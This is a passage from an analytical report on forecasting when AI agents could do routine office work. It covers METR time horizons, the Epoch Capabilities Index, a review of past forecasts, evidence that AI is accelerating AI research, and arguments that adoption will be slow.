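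At one doubling every four months, a constant 16-fold gap would mean a delay of only 16 months. Slower growth would matter more. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the usual extrapolations predict. Four months is a short period, and METR's finding of similar growth across fields is evidence against a slowdown. But if Naam is right, projections for real work need a longer doubling time as well as a lower starting point.

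The method fails for some work. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety found that human working time did not predict whether agents would succeed on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, so β in the formula is close to zero. Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8% of the projects. If it passes 15.8% at every length, its curve never reaches 50%, so it has no 50% horizon. Even a small nonzero slope gives absurd horizons. Suppose the curve passes through 15.8% at the median project length of 11.5 hours. If β is 0.05, the 50% horizon is about four millionths of a second. If β is −0.05, so that agents do slightly better on longer projects, they reach 50% only on projects that take 15 million years.

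Freelance projects may not be unusual. Nguyen and Fithian mention that METR had the same trouble with tasks that involve understanding video. They also mention that a 2026 paper by Mertens and colleagues found that the time a task takes humans predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Anyone applying the method to an accounts department should first check that agents fail more often at the disputes that take clerks longest.

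### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't need human times. It combines many benchmarks into one number by using item-response theory, which test designers use to compare pupils who have sat different exams. The simplest models of this kind estimate the ability C of each AI and the difficulty D of each task together, from the pattern of successes and failures:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(C − D).

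The index depends less on any one set of tasks because it can draw on many benchmarks. But its units are harder to interpret than hours, as Nguyen and Fithian note. A manager can picture a two-hour task but can't tell from a score of 166 what a model can do.

That was GPT-6 Astra's score, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. But on software alone, Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra, 167 to 164. On office tests, Astra did better on Zapier's workflows and Fable 5.1 did better on the long desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0. A two-point difference therefore helps little in choosing a model for office work, and even the models at the top of the index fell short on Epoch's own office tasks.

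A forecaster can project the index by extending the line of top scores and then converting the result into a more meaningful measure, such as a time horizon. The conversion can be badly wrong. Naam cites one such estimate, which puts the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, more than six times the figure from the four-month trend in the example. METR had stopped adding models to its old chart in May, so the conversion had to extrapolate beyond the models that METR could measure well.

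The rate of progress can itself change. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 on a similar index, AECI. METR thinks AI itself probably drove much of the gain but found no decisive evidence. As with time horizons, a forecaster who fits a trend line to the last year of data will get a much steeper projection than one who fits it to the last three years.

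It is also unclear whether a steady rise in such an index means that agents are becoming more useful at a steady rate. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same improvement, in the way that a degree Celsius always represents the same increase in temperature.

### Extending a benchmark score

A forecaster can also project forward the trend in scores on one test that resembles the work in question. But no score can exceed 100%, so progress must appear to slow as agents approach that limit. The best agent already scores above 90% on the original OSWorld, so later agents can gain less than ten points, however good they are.

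The flattening comes from the shape of the formula. Suppose each new generation of models multiplies the odds of success on a task by four. An agent that starts with a 50% success rate rises to 80%, then 94%, then 98%. Its gains shrink from 30 percentage points to 14 and then to 4, even though its odds of success quadruple each time.

When scores are near the bottom of the scale, very different curves fit the same data. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. A straight line through those two points gives 41% in December 2027. An exponential curve reaches 100% in April 2027 and then exceeds it, which is impossible for a rate. A logistic curve, on which the odds of success grow by a constant factor each month, gives 89% in December 2027.

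The logistic curve is the most reasonable of the three because it can't exceed 100%, but its forecast of 89% is still uncertain. Two points can't show whether the odds of passing grow at a constant rate, and some of the rise came from better scaffolds, which may not improve as much again. The curve also assumes that agents can eventually pass every project. If they could never pass a fifth of them, say because those projects depend on software agents can't operate, the same two points would give a forecast of about 74%.

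## How accurate have earlier forecasts about agents been?

Most forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do by 2026, while the heads of AI companies expected it to change other companies somewhat sooner than it did. People may also have overestimated how many workers AI would replace, but few forecasts about that were precise enough to score. Nearly all the forecasts discussed here date from January 2025 or later, so the record is short.

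### Eighteen months of capability forecasts

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Some were his own, from a March 2025 article. Others came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Todd compared the groups' typical answers with the outcomes. For five formal forecasts of his own, he also checked whether the outcome fell within the range he had given. Three outcomes did, and the other two forecasts were much too low.

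Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says that reading the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked pretty well, though this is a rule of thumb rather than a calculated score.

One of Todd's misses was on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Some of the rise to 94% may come from that update, but AI had already passed 32% on the old version, a year earlier than Todd predicted.

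The panel made a similar mistake about METR's 80% time horizon. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the horizon stood at 1.5 hours when a survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. The experts' forecast implies a doubling every seven months, which matches the slower trend since 2019 rather than the faster recent one.

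Todd describes much the same error in his own early forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, and he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also thought about test scores in percentage points. When scores are low and growing exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecast of a steady few points a year will soon be far too low.

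Forecasts about mathematics were the least accurate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd recalls that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

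### A group that was about right

Epoch AI scored a different survey, in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. They did much better on capability.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (short desktop tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 55%, soon 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
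| FrontierMath | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Most respondents had heard of the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, which ran it. Nearly three-quarters had worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. People who follow AI this closely may simply have known the recent trends better. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

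Forecasters were too optimistic about scores on SWE-bench Verified, the test that most resembles a software agent's daily work, so capability forecasts are not always too low, even for agents. Some forecasters had reasoned that scores usually rise quickly once they start climbing.

The respondents' most striking error was to underestimate the three companies' combined annualised revenue, which is what they would earn in a year at their current rate. It was nearly twice what the respondents expected. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling it would have given only $19.2 billion.

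### Grading a whole scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described how AI might develop up to the end of 2027, with many dates and numbers. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compared the actual pace of change on each measure with the scenario's. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had a leading company worth $500 billion by June, and OpenAI reached that value by October, which took about six months instead of two, or roughly a third of the predicted pace.

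Across all the measures, progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, the estimate rose to about 75% in July 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90% in August. At 75%, something the scenario places 12 months away takes 16 months.

The rise from 65% to 75% is no larger than the difference made by the choice of average. The 65% figure from February averages over categories of prediction, and averaging the same data over individual predictions would have given 75%. The grade for the time horizon is also sensitive to the choice of projection. METR's results were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central projection from the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error.

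The overall figure also combines measures of capability and revenue. Scores on SWE-bench Verified reached 74.5% by mid-2025, well below the forecast 85%, while OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast $18 billion. More recently, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario.

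Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 for their scenario because they thought it was the single most likely year for AI to match people in every area. They thought it could also take much longer, so the date by which they gave it a 50% chance was later than 2027. If the scenario runs late, that doesn't prove they expected everything too soon.

### "Join the workforce"

In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote in *Reflections* that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and "materially change the output of companies".

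Altman's forecast came true if a few agents doing real work at a few companies is enough. Microsoft's .NET team, for instance, began using a coding agent that May. But the forecast was wrong if he meant companies in general, since only about a quarter of respondents at large organisations in McKinsey's 2025 survey were scaling agents, and most respondents did not report any gain in profit from AI. The word "may" also makes the forecast almost impossible to refute. It would have been much easier to score a forecast that a tenth of large companies would have agents handling customer accounts by December 2025.

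### Ninety percent of the code

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more precise. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (10 March 2025), he said he expected a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially ..." of it.

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took it to be 90% of all code produced, and on that reading the forecast failed. Even at the software company that He and colleagues studied, which was pushing its developers to use AI, AI's share reached about 90% only by April 2026. That was 13 months after Amodei spoke, two to four times as long as he had predicted, so the slower end of Todd's rule would have been about right for this company. If Amodei meant only code at AI companies, his forecast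 looks better, but the evidence still doesn't establish that he was right. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he wrote that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies", and "most" can mean much less than 90%.

Fortune added that the prediction "could kill thousands of jobs in software development". In the talk itself, Amodei said that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and make the overall design decisions. He expected AI to make them more productive as long as some of this work remained, although he thought AI would eventually take over that work too. The forecast with a deadline was therefore about adoption, so the continued employment of programmers in 2026 isn't evidence against it.

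### Agents that stumble

*AI 2027* also predicted that agents would disappoint at first. It described the agents of mid-2025 as "impressive in theory (and in cherry-picked examples), but in practice unreliable", and said that those sold as personal assistants would "struggle to get widespread usage".

This prediction could be true only if agents failed at most real jobs and remained uncommon outside a few specialised uses. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that both had happened, and other researchers' evidence supports them on reliability. In October 2025 the best agent passed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. But the passage also said that many companies would find uses for agents and that coding agents were beginning to transform their profession, so it was compatible with some success too.

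The disappointment was also brief in software. Claude Code's annualized revenue was already over $500 million by September 2025. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) were writing in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". They also admitted that progress had been faster than they expected. A company that tried an agent in mid-2025 and gave up would have been right about that agent, but its experience would have been a bad guide to what agents could do a year later.

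### Did people overestimate job losses?

The usual summary of this record is that people underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how soon it will replace workers. The best evidence for the overestimate is that more than twice as many executives expected job cuts in McKinsey's 2025 survey as reported them a year later. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. But the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, according to a count quoted in the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

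Forecasters as a group did not make this mistake, however. Todd reports that most of them, himself included, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. They slightly underestimated everyday use, typically forecasting that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the actual share was 5.7%.

The difference between forecasts of capability and forecasts of replacement may reflect who made them. Panels of experts answered most of the capability questions, while company leaders and executives made most of the bold claims about work. AI companies gain from making their products sound powerful, and an executive may predict savings to justify a budget. To tell whether the subject or the forecaster explains the difference, researchers would have to ask the same people about both capability and replacement. Todd's own forecasts are one such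 case. They were too low on capability and about right on the economy, so they support only the part of the usual summary about capability.

Forecasts about jobs are also harder to score than forecasts about test results. SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, puts unemployment among recent American graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. Someone who predicted in 2023 that AI would make it harder for graduates to find work could claim to be right, but nobody knows how much of the rise AI caused.

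### What gets remembered and scored

AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous website that uses two AI models to check its verdicts, lists both Altman's and Amodei's forecasts as missed. Only one of the five forecasts it has settled came true. These five are not a random sample, because the site picks "the loudest public predictions about AI", which tend to be extreme. Even if they were random, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. The site also scored Hinton's forecast by whether radiologists lost their jobs, although he claimed only that AI would outperform them.

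Forecasters also remember their own predictions selectively. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there", but acknowledged that he might not have predicted the specific direction of code. A two-year error matters little in a ten-year forecast, but it would make a forecast for December 2027 nearly useless.

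Scoring forecasts before their deadline favours optimists when progress is fast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The companies passed that in July, so Todd could already say in October that the forecast was too low. His own median for the leading AI companies was $225 billion. He admits that may prove too high, but in October it was too early to count it as a miss.

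The questions also provide fewer independent results than their number suggests. Mathematics scores, time horizons and revenue all rose quickly partly because the faster trend since 2024 continued, so forecasters would have looked right or wrong on most of the questions at once, depending on whether they expected that trend to last. The forecasts for 2027 to 2029 depend on whether it continues for another one to three years. If it slows, a forecaster who has learned from Todd's review to trust the steepest recent trend will expect too much.

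## What do forecasters expect by the end of 2029?

Several well-informed forecasters expect AI to match people at nearly all computer-based work by the end of 2029, and some give it at least even odds by the end of 2027. Researchers who study how technologies spread expect offices to change over decades. The two groups disagree widely about what ordinary offices will look like in December 2029. They disagree less about December 2027, because an AI that appeared late that year would hardly have reached departments such as accounts by then.

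The boldest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, where Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts in November 2026. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 (Digg, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports the view of another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, who defines AGI differently. The forecasting group Sentinel and Dwarkesh Patel have also revised their forecasts (Nextgov/FCW, 2026; Mowshowitz, 2026). The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked about work in 2025. Gartner, a technology research firm, predicted in 2025 that over 40% of agentic AI projects will be canceled by the end of 2027. It had published a forecast about customer service a few months earlier.

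| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast and any condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human ones | Likely during 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
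| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 (previously 2031) |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 | Share of US working hours in which people use generative AI | 18% in 2030 (median expert) |
| Gartner, June 2025 | Cancelled agent projects | Over 40% by the end of 2027 |
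| Gartner, June 2025 | Day-to-day work decisions that agents make on their own | At least 15% in 2028 |
| Gartner, June 2025 | Business software that includes agents | 33% in 2028 |
| Gartner, March 2025 | Common customer-service problems that agents resolve without a person | 80% by 2029 |

Legg's "Minimal AGI" is an agent that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do, which would cover most of an accounts clerk's job. Hassabis sets a much higher standard and has proposed testing whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. No accounts clerk could pass that test, so Hassabis's later date doesn't imply that agents will take until then to be able to do routine office work.

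The November dates also share some of their evidence. Mowshowitz presents the revisions by the AI Futures Project and Patel as reactions to a report that METR published on 5 November. Together, the two revisions should therefore count for less than two independent forecasts.

The expert panel forecasts that people will use AI in 18% of working hours, roughly three times the 2025 figure of 5.7%. This measure excludes work that agents do unattended, such as settling invoices, so it could even fall if agents took over whole tasks.

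Gartner's cancellation forecast implies that up to 60% of projects will survive, although it is often quoted as a prediction that agents will fail. Gartner expects the cancellations to come from rising costs, unclear business value and weak risk controls. A 2025 agent that a company drops would count towards the 40% even if the company starts again with a much better one in 2027. The 2028 forecasts are hard to check because nobody counts day-to-day decisions, and software can include an agent that its users never switch on. The customer-service forecast is the closest to routine office work, but whether it comes true depends largely on which problems count as common.

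### From Anthropic's laboratory to the office

The AI Futures Project's argument for 2027 starts with the speed of research at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees between 12 August and 29 October 2026.

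The main published measurement is a 1.9-fold acceleration in the progress of Anthropic's models on AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, one year brings almost as much progress as two years did before. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3.

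The next premise is that AI caused most of the change. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause most of it, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. (Attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI gives almost the same figure.) Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

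A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup for the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in two steps. Capability grows through more computing power and through better software. If software normally supplies a share s of the growth and computing power keeps growing as before, then speeding up the total by a factor A requires software progress to speed up by

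1 + (A − 1)/s.

With A = 2 and s between one half and two-thirds, software progress speeds up 2.5 to 3 times, which matches Cotra's estimate. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't change, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this figure to about 10 because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12.

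Lifland and colleagues extend several trends to the point where a company would prefer a research team made up only of AIs to the best human team working without AI.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI does | Late 2027 |
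| Extend the growth in the speedup from each added point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own speedup | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full forecasting model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The full model gives an earlier date because it lets automation speed up progress further. The date moves later if the runs must also match a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026. The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since nearly all of them depend heavily on recent data from Anthropic.

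The argument is that AI researchers would then quickly produce an AI that can do everything else. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) describes one way this could reach office work, in which an AI company pays people to record themselves doing a task and adds the recordings to the next round of training. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

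This last step has the least direct evidence. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and in November the best public models still failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would need no more than 20 minutes of a person's time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments and produced the first issues of a newsletter for equipment salespeople. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get this from a team of business students. But Mollick stopped before the business opened and suspected it would have needed a few hours of human work a week. On other tasks, the model didn't detect its own lapses of taste, though it could fix them in minutes once told.

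The 35–65% probability is also conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, so any real chance of one lowers the unconditional probability. The forecasters themselves want a slowdown, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible.

### How solid is the evidence from Anthropic?

According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters a lot for the extrapolations, but outsiders largely can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted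 evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together.

The published measurement is less robust than its confidence interval suggests, because other reasonable analyses of the same index give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this difference may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Using 1.4 in Cotra's calculation, with the same shares for software, gives a labour speedup of about 2.6 to 3.2 before the adjustment for harder ideas, which would make the staff's estimate of 12 look far too high.

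In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The acceleration is clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz finds it unsurprising, but the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

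AI progress may also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A better training method can speed up progress for a while without starting a cycle in which AI improves AI. METR's estimate covers a later period, so it doesn't contradict Epoch's explanation, but together they show that the cause of acceleration is hard to identify from the scores.

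Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI speeds up its research. A faster pace may attract investors, but it also brings the company closer to a threshold in its safety policy, which it defines as a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

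Self-reports affect the forecast dates directly. In August, Lifland and colleagues published a simple model for the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would keep in preference to its human software engineers. They assumed that the gain from AI, meaning the speedup U minus 1, doubles every d months. The time until the speedup reaches a required level U* is then

d × log₂((U* − 1)/(U − 1)).

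Kokotajlo's central values were a speedup of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and a required speedup of 20. These values put the date about 21 months away, in May 2028. The starting value came partly from an April survey of Anthropic employees, whose average answer was 4, and partly from METR's second trial with developers, whose low estimate was 1.04. Starting from 4 moves the date to September 2027, and starting from 1.04 moves it to spring 2030. Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, which is reasonable because the trial was missing many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Even so, much of the difference between a forecast for 2027 and one for 2030 comes from people's impressions of their own productivity.

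The forecasts have also moved quickly. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August he moved it to November 2027. Lifland's median in August was January 2030, with a 10% chance of arrival by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after October 2070. Then a single report changed the whole group's outlook. It is reasonable to revise forecasts often when the evidence changes, but another surprising report could move the dates just as far in the other direction.

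### What Google DeepMind found

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research a few weeks before METR's report. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for one of its models, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

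The steady index is stronger evidence against a general acceleration than the 88% figure. A developer who writes two sentences of instructions and gets back 500 lines of code has steered the change but may have saved a day. Similarly, a clerk could approve every letter an agent drafts and still handle three times as many disputes. The 88% figure does show that people were needed for most changes, so their time could still limit the pace.

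On 29 November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. His remark may be compatible with the October report, because AI could contribute a great deal while other sources of progress slow down, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Google's use of AI may also have changed over the autumn. But an interview remark about faster product launches is weaker evidence than a detailed safety report, and neither shows that Google has doubled its pace, as METR thinks Anthropic has.

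Anthropic may use AI more effectively in research than Google does, or Google's research may have more steps that AI can't yet do. If either is true, the acceleration is real but depends on how a laboratory organises its work, which makes it a less certain basis for predicting what will happen across the economy.

### Why adoption could take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy slowly. They expect it to do so as electricity and the internet did, through people and institutions that decide how to use it. They call all three technologies "normal", by which they don't mean unimportant.

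Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the building of useful products, and both of these from adoption. A new model can appear in a day. Turning it into a product that works reliably on a company's own cases takes longer, because developers learn what goes wrong only by using it. Companies then have to retrain staff, reassign responsibility and reorganise work, and the law may have to change as well. Because each stage has its own limits, faster progress in methods can leave adoption almost as slow as before. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades.

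Electrification is their main precedent. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but factories saw little gain in productivity for about 40 years. The economic historian Paul David described this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Around 1900, electric motors provided slightly less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly another two decades to reach half.

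A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. Owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft. That saved some fuel, but the work stayed the same and the machines were still crowded around the shaft. The larger gains came when each machine got its own small motor. Factories could then spread over a single floor, arrange machines in the order of production and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Owners needed new buildings, engineers who could design them and workers with different skills.

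An office that uses an agent to draft the same letters for the same approvals has automated a task without changing how the work is organised. The larger gains come from reorganising the work, as at Cabot Bank, but managers have to work out such changes for each kind of office, and a better model doesn't help them predict which colleagues will agree.

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), where they objected to readers adopting it because GPT-5 had disappointed them. Their thesis never required models to stop improving, so the rapid progress of 2026 doesn't refute it. They also rejected the idea of a simple middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. They are expanding the argument into a book due in 2027.

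Historians of technology have more recently supported this view. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a November talk from How to Think About Technology, describes people as taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". The McKinsey survey is also mostly consistent with this view. Agents improved enormously over the year, but only large organisations scaled them more widely, and the share of respondents reporting any gain in profit from AI barely changed.

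### Does software have to follow electricity?

An office can try an AI agent the same afternoon it decides to, because it already has computers and an internet connection, whereas a factory owner who wanted electric motors needed a power line, new machinery and often a new building. Coding agents, for example, have spread faster than any maker of electric motors could have supplied its customers. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that Claude Code's annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion in early February 2026, nine months after its release.

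Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that buying a product is only the start of adopting it. Programmers also had automatic tests and version control before agents arrived, while most accounts departments have nothing comparable. The revenue shows that one profession with unusually favourable conditions took up agents within a year, but it is weaker evidence about offices that would first have to create those conditions.

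Agents can do part of the work of installing agents, which is the more serious challenge to the electrification comparison, since an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. An agent can write a connector to an old ledger, convert records to a new format and build tests from past disputes. It can also read five years of correspondence and draft a guide to the unwritten rules that experienced clerks follow. GitHub's engineers used agents to replace software that they would not otherwise have had the resources to rewrite. theahura goes further and sees no reason why AI couldn't do anything a person can, including managing other AIs.

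How much this helps depends on what causes the delay. Suppose a company needs 18 months to hand its invoice disputes to an agent. Technical and clerical work takes 12 of those months, and the other six are spent waiting for the auditors, the end of a software contract and the finance director's approval. If agents do the work ten times as fast, the change takes about seven months. If the work takes only six months and the waiting takes 12, the change still takes about twelve and a half months with the same agents.

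This is also where the two views disagree most. An AI that could do all white-collar work would have the skills of the consultant, the programmer and the trainer who help companies adopt it, so under the fast view companies wouldn't have to get better at adopting technology. People would still have to let the AI do the job, though. A supplier may insist on having a person to complain to, and a finance director who remains responsible for payments may keep an approval step however good the agent is. Competitors could put pressure on that director by offering the same service for less, but customers take years to switch, and many public offices have no competitors.

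### What would be different in an accounts department

Neither group has published figures for routine office work, so the expectations in this table are inferences from their arguments.

| What to observe | If the fast view is right | If the slow view is right |
|---|---|---|
| The best agents, December 2027 | About as likely as not to do a clerk's whole job in tests, including judgement and discretion | Much better in tests, but each office still has to find out where they fail |
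| Ordinary offices, December 2027 | Mostly unchanged, with very rapid change at some AI companies and new firms | Mostly unchanged, with more drafting and sorting by agents |
| Approval steps, December 2029 | People keep them mainly where the law or a customer requires it | People keep them for most payments, promises and unusual cases |
| Clerical jobs, December 2029 | Large cuts are possible, including among experienced staff | Employers hire fewer juniors, and total numbers fall gradually |

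A survey in December 2027 would be a poor way to decide between the views. The Census Bureau's measure of AI use rose from 17.3% to 24.6% of businesses in the past year, and at that pace it would reach about 35% by then. An AI that appeared in October 2027 would have had only a few weeks to change the figure, and much of its effect would be inside companies that already used AI, which the measure already counts.

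The same straight line reaches about 51% of businesses in December 2029. If only a quarter of those businesses were scaling agents, as McKinsey's figures for smaller organisations suggest, the share of all businesses doing so would be about 13%, compared with perhaps 6% now. That would be plausible on the slow view. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027 and nobody slows development, a figure that low two years later would be very surprising, because nearly nine in ten businesses would have hardly used agents that had been able to do the work, and help install themselves, for two years.

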